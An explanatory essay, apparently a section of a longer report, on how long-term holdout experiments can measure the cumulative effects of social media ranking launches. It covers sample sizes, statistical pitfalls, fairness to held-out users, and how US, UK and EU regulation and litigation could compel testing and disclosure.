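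- **Length:** Platforms run holdouts of twelve months or longer without a break and start a new group each year. The product stays frozen for that group as it was at the start.
- **Exceptions:** Held-out users still get changes meant specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts or worsening eating disorders, if the changes aren't meant to raise engagement or revenue.
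- **Measures:** Platforms report the share of each group still active daily at intervals such as one, six and twelve months, results from surveys or interviews about good and bad experiences, and measures of wider harms or benefits such as well-being and conflict. Platforms define these last measures but should use ones that outside researchers have validated where possible.
- **Membership:** The group matches the whole user base in demographics and in how heavily people use the product. Platforms add extra people from groups at particular risk, always including the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users and, where relevant, minors.
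- **Publication:** Platforms publish the combined results, the size of the group, and which groups they oversampled and why.
- **Audit:** An independent auditor checks the experiment every year, including who is in the holdout and how both recommender systems work.

Companies wouldn't have to reveal which changes they launched. Moehring and colleagues expect publication itself to change behaviour, because a company would want to show that a year of launches had left people more satisfied and more likely to stay. But the Twitter and Meta holdouts they cite were voluntary and each withheld a single system, so they don't show how a company would respond to a compulsory scorecard.

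Because the holdout group restarts each year, small annual losses can add up without the total appearing in any one report. A quality budget that resets every January has the same weakness. Outsiders could multiply the published annual results together to find the total. A platform could also keep part of each holdout group frozen for several years, which the proposal's "or longer" allows.

The auditor should also check the exception for safety fixes by looking for any that the company withheld from the holdout group. Withholding a fix can make the new product look better than the old one, so the company has an incentive to do it.

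### How many people to hold out

A holdout can be small because the comparison group is huge. Suppose half of Plaza's users are still active after a year, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. The effect must then be about 2.8 times the standard error, the same multiple that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used. With n people held out and m in the comparison group, the standard error is

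√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/n + 1/m)).

When m is very large, 1/m almost disappears, and Plaza needs

n = 2.8² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 19,600.

If the two groups had to be the same size, each would need twice as many. Detecting half a point takes 78,400 held-out users.

Suppose Plaza has 20 million users and holds out 1% of them. Those 200,000 users are enough to detect a change of about 0.3 points overall. If a tenth of Plaza's users are under 18, the holdout contains 20,000 minors, just enough to detect a one-point change in that group. A holdout of 20,000 users would contain only 2,000 minors, too few to detect a change much smaller than three points, which is why the proposal calls for oversampling.

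Plaza's holdout includes only 2,000 of the heaviest 1% of users. If 95% of them normally stay, their retention varies less than the average user's, and Plaza needs about 3,700 of them in the holdout to detect a one-point change. It should hold out nearly 2% of this group, then give them less weight when it calculates results for everyone. It has to identify them by how much they used the product before the freeze, since the launches may change how much people use it.

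Surveys need far more people. To detect a change in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations against a very large comparison group, Plaza needs about 3,100 answers from the holdout. Meta sent 9.6 million invitations to get 53,083 usable answers, about one for every 181 people invited. At that rate, Plaza would have to hold out around 570,000 users. It could hold out fewer by inviting people several times during the year, or by asking narrower questions whose answers a year of launches would change more.

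### Old models and shared data

A holdout can make a company's launches look better than they are if engineers neglect the old version. A ranking model trained last January has no data on this summer's songs, jokes or new accounts. Suppose Plaza's launches reduce retention by one point, but its outdated models reduce the holdout's retention by two. The launches then appear to raise retention by one point. Moehring and colleagues warn about this, and about companies neglecting the old version deliberately.

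Plaza should therefore freeze the ranker's design, including its inputs and weights, and keep retraining its models. A model trained only on the holdout's clicks may predict badly, because they are only 1% of what the main ranker learns from. But training on everyone's clicks lets the new product influence the old one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new algorithm that gets people to engage with more recent posts. The old algorithm trains on the same data, so it learns about those posts too, and the difference between the two groups no longer measures the new algorithm's full effect.

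Luo and colleagues argued that this problem was limited in their study of bedtime reminders, partly because only 10% of users got the treatment and the platform updated its models in batches. A year-long holdout lacks both protections, because about 99% of the shared data comes from people using the new product and the models have many months to train on it.

An auditor could test whether the company has neglected the old design by giving a random part of the holdout a freshly retrained copy of it. If those people return more often than the rest of the holdout, part of the company's reported gain comes from that neglect rather than from the new design.

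### Friends, leavers and broken code

Held-out users still share a network with everyone else. Twitter's chronological group saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared, and Huszár and colleagues think this made their estimates too small. Spillover can also hide a loss. If Plaza's reply weight makes the whole network more quarrelsome, held-out users are affected too, so a 1% holdout would not show the damage even after ten years.

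Plaza could instead hold out whole clusters of friends, which keeps more of the spillover inside each group. But friends behave alike, so each additional friend provides less information than a stranger would. The required number of people grows by a factor of

1 + (c − 1) × r,

where c is the size of a cluster and r is the correlation between its members. With clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the 19,600 people become about 67,600. Friendships between clusters would still let some of the effect through.

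People who leave cause a different problem. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, list survivorship bias among the dangers of long tests at Microsoft. Suppose half of Plaza's users rate it 8 out of 10 and half rate it 4, for an average of 6. A year of launches lowers everyone's rating by half a point, and 40% of the less satisfied half leave. The average among those who remain is

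(50 × 7.5 + 30 × 3.5) / 80 = 6.0.

A survey of current users would find no change, even though every one of them is less satisfied. Plaza should report retention next to the survey results and email the same questions to people who have left.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether people leaving Facebook could explain their result. The median user with ads had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, 11 days longer than the median user without ads. The researchers also added enough imaginary long-standing users to the ad-free group to remove that difference. The comparison stayed non-significant whether they gave these users the lowest or the highest valuations.

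Dmitriev and colleagues also discuss the problem of deleted cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. Someone who deletes a cookie can land in the other group on the next visit, and over a year this mixes the groups. Platforms that require a login can avoid this by assigning accounts, rather than browsers, to groups.

Holdouts also take a lot of work to maintain. The old code for every withheld launch has to keep working, so Plaza would have to support old versions of forty features for a year. If one breaks and nobody notices, the company will be comparing its new product with a faulty one. Statsig recommends checking holdouts about once a month. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* adds that a single team can contaminate a holdout by forgetting to exclude its members, so Spotify's software can enforce the exclusion for everyone. Some server changes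 can't be withheld, and the company should list them with the results.

The Knight-Georgetown proposal calls for twelve-month holdouts, twice as long as is usual at Facebook, which would add significant work. The lost revenue would be a smaller burden. If a year of launches raises revenue per user by 5%, holding out 1% of users costs about 0.05% of revenue.

### Fairness to the people held out

Someone in a holdout may go without useful improvements for a year and never know it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms rarely tell users about A/B tests and don't ask for their consent. The ad-free study reports that no ethics board reviewed it. People can also notice what they are missing. *Experimental Design with Host Networks* (2026) says that withholding a widely advertised Airbnb feature confuses and annoys people in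 the control group, especially when colleagues have it. That annoyance could lower their survey scores, which would make the launches look better.

The usual reply is that a company without an experiment would give everyone whatever it believes works. A Petrie-Flom Center (2015) article describes managers who avoid experiments for fear of outrage and then impose the policy their intuition favours. The reply is especially strong for holdouts, because held-out users keep a product that everyone had a year earlier. The other 99% get a combination of changes that nobody has tested over a long period, and the held-out users are better off if those changes turn out to be harmful.

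Researchers disagree about whether the public minds being experimented on. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* argues that people object to harmful policies rather than to experiments, and even tolerate such policies slightly better as part of an experiment. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) respond to similar research, saying that the research's own direct replication found that people rated an experiment lower than the policies it compared.

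The reply weakens once results come in. If six months of data clearly show that a launch protects teenagers, Plaza can no longer say it doesn't know which group is better off. It should decide before the freeze what evidence would end the holdout early, as medical researchers do in trials. This is more important with oversampling, which places more minors on the old product. Plaza could also tell all users that it runs holdouts and let people leave them. It would have to keep counting anyone who left as part of their original group, since otherwise the most dissatisfied would drop out of the comparison. Twitter did the same for people who left its ranked feed, and kept counting them as ranked users after they had switched it off.

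### What the holdout counts

Statsig says that Facebook's six-month holdouts fitted the company's cycle of goals and performance reviews. If a team's goal is to raise daily active users, such a holdout strengthens selection for that metric, because it corrects the team's reported gains for the winner's curse and captures effects, such as habits, that develop after a two-week test. The holdout becomes another outer loop, this one around the launch cycle, with a six-month horizon.

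Suppose Plaza can expand one of two teams, and has three sets of results for each:

| | Feed team | Groups team |
|---|---|---|
| Days active, sum of separate tests | +1.5% | +1.8% |
| Days active, measured by holdout | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| User satisfaction, measured by holdout | −0.5% | +0.6% |

Plaza would expand the groups team if it relied on the separate tests, partly because that team had been lucky. An accurate holdout scored on days active would lead it to expand the feed team instead, which is a worse decision for users even though the measurement is better, because the feed team's launches make them less satisfied. If Plaza scored the same holdout on satisfaction, it would choose the groups team again.

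A holdout scored on user value can therefore check the launch cycle if a bad result has consequences. Plaza could stop a team's engagement launches until it finds the cause of a fall in satisfaction. To find the cause, it could switch off half of the team's launches for a random group of users, see whether satisfaction recovers, and then repeat the test within the half that contains the problem. If a single launch is responsible, six rounds are enough to find it among forty. If the harm comes from many small losses or from a combination of launches, the search may fail, and Plaza would have to withdraw a whole batch.

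Facebook's minimum integrity holdout, which switched off some quality terms, took two years to show its lasting effect on activity, so teams shouldn't end a comparison because the result is satisfactory after six months. A team looks better whenever the holdout group's old version breaks, so someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the result should maintain that version.

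## Who outside the company could impose these constraints?

Plaza could adopt strict guardrails, reserve some survey questions and run year-long holdouts, but its next chief executive could quickly drop them all. Making such rules hard to drop requires someone outside the company. Legislators, regulators and courts have tried several approaches, which affect different parts of the launch process.

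| Route | Stage it reaches | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETOUR Act (US bill) | Before a test | Services with more than 100 million users | Never passed |
| Online Safety Act code (UK) | During a test | Services that test recommenders on users and have a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm | In force |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Before a major launch, then every year | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | In force |
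| Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act (Minnesota) | After a test | Platforms with more than 10,000 account holders in the state | In effect, but apparently not yet enforced against the largest companies |
| Liability suits | After the harm | Any company that someone can sue | Thousands pending in the US |

### Before a test

US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act (Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act) in 2019, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. It would bar large platforms from sorting users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without their informed consent. Each platform would also need an independent review board that could approve, change or reject such research, and would have to tell users and the public at least once every 90 days about experiments meant to increase engagement. The bill defines behavioural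 research broadly, as the study of people's observable actions, so it seems to cover most A/B tests of a ranking change.

A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year would send its board about 40 every working day. The board could hardly discuss each one, so it would probably approve whole classes of test in advance and look closely at a few. If 2% of the platform's 200 million users consented to experiments, it could still test on four million people, which is enough for most purposes. But people who volunteer may react differently from those who don't, and the company would launch the winning version to all 200 million. If Plaza were large enough for the bill to cover it, its engineers would need users' consent to test a reply weight of 5 on half the user base, but not to launch it to everyone.

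Some newer laws instead prohibit certain variants that a company could otherwise test and launch. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111*, which Governor Tim Walz signed in May 2026, forbids platforms to put "addictive interface features" on the accounts of children aged 15 or younger. These features include infinite scrolling, autoplay, counts of likes, rewards for frequent use, most push notifications, and feeds selected using a child's personal information. Parents can sue, and a platform that breaks the law knowingly or recklessly owes at least $10,000 to a family that wins. Walz accused powerful companies of using children "as a testing ground to make algorithms more addictive", according to KAXE's *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for MN children* (2026).

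A ban like this blocks a feature however well it performs in a test, which no guardrail based on an average can guarantee. But the company can keep testing and launching everything else as before. The Minnesota law still allows notifications of messages that people send each other, so a team with a retention target could add a button that lets a child "wave" at twenty friends at once. The team would have its test result before lawyers settled whether a wave counts as a message from a human contact.

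### During a test

Of these rules, only the UK's adds safety metrics to companies' tests. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. Measure ICU E1 in its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommends that companies collect safety metrics when they test a content recommender system. It applies to services of any size that already run such tests and have a medium or high risk of two or more specified kinds of illegal harm. The provider can be based outside the UK.

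The code has applied since 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ofcom illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*. The 2026 text is a draft that adds later amendments and keeps the measure. The code's recommendation is weaker than a statutory requirement, but it has legal effect because a company that follows the code counts as complying with the legal duty behind it. A company may use its own method instead, but it must keep a record of what it did and how that meets the duty.

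The measure covers only illegal content, such as terrorist material or child abuse images. It does not apply to a ranking change that makes a feed more compulsive or fills it with quarrels that break no law. It also requires platforms to collect a metric but sets no limit on it. If Plaza recorded that a new ranker raised exposure to illegal posts by 3%, its staff would still have to decide whether 3% was a lot.

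The choice of metric matters too, because illegal posts are rare. Suppose one view in 10,000 contains one, and a new ranker raises that by 10%. Using the usual formula for 80% power, and treating views as independent, each group needs

15.7 × p / (0.1 × p)² = 1,570 / p = 15.7 million views,

where p is 1/10,000. Plaza's users produce that many views easily, but no team of raters can check them. In practice the company has to rely on things it can count for everyone, such as user reports and posts it later removes. Both are proxies, and a ranker that shows illegal posts mainly to people who like them would raise exposure without raising reports.

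The same code also says that the most senior governance body of a large service should review the management of illegal-harm risks every year. Large services with several kinds of risk should also have an internal function that gives independent assurance that their safety measures work. This comes close to giving control of the rules to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, although that person is still a company employee. In evidence to Ofcom, the Integrity Institute argued that governance also includes the metrics a company uses to measure success, how it tests its systems and how it weighs safety against growth.

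### Before a launch

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before they deploy any functionality likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and effects on minors, elections and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their recommender systems. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

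The European Commission has used the rule on new features against TikTok. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain with a programme that let users earn points, exchangeable for rewards such as gift cards, by watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch, and did not have to prove that anyone had become addicted. It threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok did so itself within days. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU.

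Paying people to watch videos is an easy case, however. Nobody would say that raising a reply weight from 2 to 5, which increases days active by 0.25%, has a critical impact, but forty such launches together easily could. A legal threshold applied to one feature at a time misses this cumulative effect, as does a guardrail applied to one launch at a time, so the annual assessment has to catch it.

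The Commission's investigation of TikTok's main app comes closer to addressing that kind of accumulated design. In preliminary findings in February 2026, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. It thought TikTok had failed to assess properly how these could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not a final decision. How often people open an app, which the Commission treated as a possible sign of compulsive use, is close to sessions per user, the metric that Bing adopted as a sign of satisfaction and that Facebook protected when it softened its demotion of objectionable posts.

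Independent auditors must check each very large platform's compliance every year, at the platform's expense. The European Commission can demand an explanation of how a company designs and tests its recommender. Researchers vetted by a national authority can request internal data to study systemic risk. The detailed rules, in force since October 2025, list A/B test results as an example of data they can request. This could give outsiders broader access to launch records than they have anywhere else, though researchers still have to know roughly what to request, and companies can object on security or trade-secret grounds.

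### After a test

Clause (5) of the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires a platform to post on its website a description of all product experiments on 1,000 or more users, with the results for "all experimental conditions". A company that left out the variants that did badly would not be reporting all conditions, even though the clause doesn't mention negative results.

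The threshold of 1,000 users is well chosen because a company can't stay below it and still learn much about its ranker. With 500 people in each group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, but ranking changes typically move broad outcomes by less than 0.05. Splitting a large test into small ones wouldn't help either, since Plaza's reply test with two million people would have to become more than two thousand tests.

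The results that platforms must publish cover less than the list of experiments does. Platforms must report how a change affected users' viewing of or engagement with three kinds of content: what users indicate is high or low quality, what fits or doesn't fit the preferences they have expressed, and what breaks the platform's own rules. They don't have to report effects on retention, time spent or well-being. It is also unclear what a company must report if it never asked users about quality during the test. If it doesn't have to report anything, the easiest way to comply is to stop asking users about quality.

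Other clauses would fill part of this gap. Platforms must publish several percentiles of the time people spend on them, up to the 99.9th, which would reveal very heavy use without a survey. They must also report how many notifications they send in each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. A researcher could track these figures over several years of launches, but without a control group, a rise could have causes other than the launches.

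The Act took effect on 1 July 2025, but it has had little chance to work. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, sued the day before. According to MediaPost, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, agreed not to enforce the Act against NetChoice's members until a federal judge rules on the group's request for an injunction, with the last written arguments due in January 2026. The judge appears not to have ruled yet. The legislature amended the same section in May 2026 but did not change the clause on experiments.

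### After the harm

Courts are the last of the outside bodies to act on the launch process. The settlement that changed Instagram's defaults for teenagers came years after the launches it corrected. Plaintiffs also rarely have to identify a specific launch, because they can challenge the product's design as a whole.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over its internal documents, a power that most regulators have used less. Minnesota is suing TikTok, alleging that it designed its app to be harmfully addictive. *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss any of the case, so the state can now seek evidence from TikTok. So far the court has decided only that the claims would be legally valid if the alleged facts were true. If the evidence includes test results, they may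 show which harms TikTok measured and what it did next.

Liability deters a company only if someone connects a harm to a decision. Suppose a Plaza launch earns $4 million a year for five years and has a 1% chance of leading to a $500 million judgment. The expected penalty is $5 million and the gain is $20 million, so a company that cared only about money would launch. If it made a hundred such launches, it might lose one $500 million case, and the risk would not have appeared on any team's dashboard.

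Lawsuits can also discourage companies from measuring harm. A survey that finds harm is useful to engineers, but a plaintiff can also use it to show that the company knew, so a cautious lawyer may advise against running it. A duty to measure, such as Ofcom's, removes that option for the harms it covers.

### Why open the experiments and not the code?

Politicians who want to know how a feed works usually ask for "the algorithm". X has published much of its code, and people learned from it, for example, that the ranker gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. But they couldn't learn from the code how raising the reply weight from 2 to 5 affects users, because that depends on the trained models, the posts people write and how readers react. Plaza's two-week test measured that effect directly, in days active and "not interested" clicks, and someone who can't program can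 read the results.

Experiments record the options a company rejected. An outsider with Facebook's full source code would have seen only the mild demotion of posts that users called bad for the world, and might have thought it a reasonable effort. The test report also included the stricter version Facebook had rejected and how much it reduced sessions.

Ellison made a version of this argument when the Act took effect, complaining that companies had "tested powerful and addictive new algorithms and features on Minnesotans effectively in secret" (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *‘Speech-police regime’*, 2025). His Act would only partly have exposed the Facebook case. The company would have had to publish how each version changed the viewing of posts that users considered low quality, and readers would have seen that the strict version had the larger effect. But clause (5) doesn't require companies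 to publish the effect on sessions, which explained Facebook's choice, or which version they launched. A better rule would also require them to publish the launch decision and the metric they based it on.

Code is still useful because it can show that a platform boosts its owner's posts, which test results reveal only if somebody tested that. Test reports would also need a common format that software can search, because nobody will read 10,000 of them a year from each platform, many about minor changes such as the colour of a button. Each report would need to give the main metric, the guardrails, the size of each effect and its uncertainty. Minnesota's clause doesn't specify such a format.

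### Can a state compel this?

In the United States, the main obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. According to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*, NetChoice compares ranking algorithms to a newspaper's editorial decisions, and a state can't make a newspaper explain how it chooses its front page. NetChoice (2025) adds that the Minnesota law is vague, takes trade secrets without compensation, and demands worldwide data.

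The Supreme Court supported this comparison in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024. The majority treated a feed as expression when the platform shapes it by its own standards about content. But it expressly left open the case of an algorithm that responds only to how users behave, without regard to any independent standard. A feed that sorts purely by predicted engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that also demotes clickbait and insults. Nearly every large platform uses some quality signals, so the question the Court left open may affect few of them.

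States can more easily require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, so how a court classifies Minnesota's clauses could decide the case. The number of people who saw rule-breaking posts under each version of a ranker looks like a fact. An explanation of how a company "assesses the quality of content", which clause (2) requires, is closer to an editor's reasons. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. NetChoice (2026) cites that ruling against a separate Minnesota law on warning labels. The ruling doesn't bind Minnesota's courts, because the state is in a different federal circuit. It also concerned a different sort of information from experiment results. Clause (5) probably has better prospects than clause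 (2), but a judge could block both.

One of NetChoice's arguments against the Act is harder to answer by redrafting it. Paul Taske, NetChoice's associate director of litigation, told the Star Tribune that the Act pressures websites to change how their algorithms distribute posts, and that the government may not do this directly or indirectly. Supporters of disclosure largely agree that it creates pressure. The Knight-Georgetown group wants companies to publish holdout results because it expects publication to change what they launch, and opponents of disclosure will quote that expected effect in court.

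Recent rulings on neighbouring laws point both ways:

- In November 2025 a judge blocked a Colorado law that made platforms tell minors about the health effects of using them, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports.
- A month later another judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs, algorithms and features that companies know can have harmful effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).
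- In August 2026 Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused requests from TikTok, Meta and YouTube to block parts of California's law on addictive feeds for minors.

All three are early decisions, and none concerns the publication of experiments. The Arkansas law depended on what a company knew, which should worry anyone drafting a rule about launches. Vagueness is a risk for Minnesota too. Jane Kirtley, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the Star Tribune that vagueness challenges have succeeded before, because people who can't tell what a law forbids tend to censor themselves. *S.F. No. 4696* (Syverson, 2024), a summary of the original bill, lists "click" and "optimize" among the defined terms, but not "product experiment".

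European companies and regulators don't face this obstacle, so EU law may well be the first to give outsiders a large set of launch records.

### Secrets and selective reports

Companies have a fair point about trade secrets. A competitor that read Plaza's results would learn from a thousand tests without running them, and would know which 900 or so ideas to skip. Taske also argues that published algorithms would help bad actors. Writers who learned that replies count for more would write more provocative posts.

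X's decision to publish its ranking weights suggests that a company can tolerate the harm from disclosure, at least if it wants the publicity. Delaying publication would reduce that harm further, because a rival gains much less from a year-old result. The EU's approach of giving access to vetted researchers protects secrets better but informs the public more slowly. The transparency section of Minnesota's law has neither a delay nor an exception for confidential results, which makes it easier to challenge.

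The results a company withholds could matter more than those it discloses. Suppose forty of Plaza's launches have no effect on quality, and each test has a standard error of 0.05%. About half will show a small gain by luck, averaging 0.04%. If Plaza publishes only those twenty, its record will show a total improvement of 0.8%, even though quality hasn't changed. Plaza could get a similar result by reporting every test but choosing the best-looking of several quality measures each time.

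Companies would find it fairly hard to hide whole experiments from an auditor. The software that assigns users to groups needs a list of every test to show people the right version, and an auditor can compare that list with the published one. Companies could more easily get away with choosing a flattering measure after a test has run. Pre-registration would make this harder if they had to deposit each test's plan with an auditor on the day the test begins. The published reports should also give confidence intervals, so that readers can see how little a small test rules out.

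### Would companies stop testing?

Rules that apply to experiments give companies a reason to run fewer of them. Ofcom's measure applies only to services that test recommenders on users, and Minnesota's clause applies only to tested changes. A company that launches a new ranker to everyone without testing it avoids both.

Public opinion may push the same way. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to remember safety precautions prints them on the doctors' badges, hangs them on posters, or randomly assigns patients to one or the other to find out which saves more lives. Participants often thought the experiment was inappropriate, even though they found it acceptable to impose either policy on everyone without testing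 it. The pattern held across nine subject areas, including healthcare and the design of self-driving cars.

Researchers, including Bas and colleagues and those they answered, still disagree about how general this aversion is. People in the studies also judged short descriptions of policies that sounded harmless. They might react differently to a company that says it doesn't know whether its new feed will make teenagers unhappy and would like to test it on 1% of them first. Still, a website that lists 10,000 experiments on the public could easily attract bad press, and a manager who remembers the outrage in 2014 over Facebook's study of emotions in the news feed may prefer not to run experiments that would have to be listed.

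How much users would lose if companies tested less depends on what the tests select for. In the earlier example of relevance and compulsion, early winners helped users and late ones harmed them slightly, whereas a variant picked at random would have no effect on average. Early on, a rule that discouraged testing would deprive users of most of their improvements. In the late phase, users would be slightly better off if Plaza launched changes at random than if it launched the ones that won on engagement. This somewhat weakens the usual warning, because "tested" means only that someone compared the versions on some metric. But an untested launch can also contain a serious bug, and nobody can learn from it. Without control groups, companies have no guardrails or holdouts, and regulators have no results to read.

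A legislator can avoid most of the problem by making the duty apply to launches. Plaza would have to report every ranking change that reaches, say, a million people, along with its test results or a statement that it ran no test. Skipping the test would save no paperwork, and the public list would show a company's untested launches next to its tested ones. The EU's rule already applies when a platform deploys a feature, whether or not anyone has tested it. A legislator could extend the rule to small changes by setting a limit on their combined effect over a year, measured against a holdout group, instead of asking whether each change is critical.
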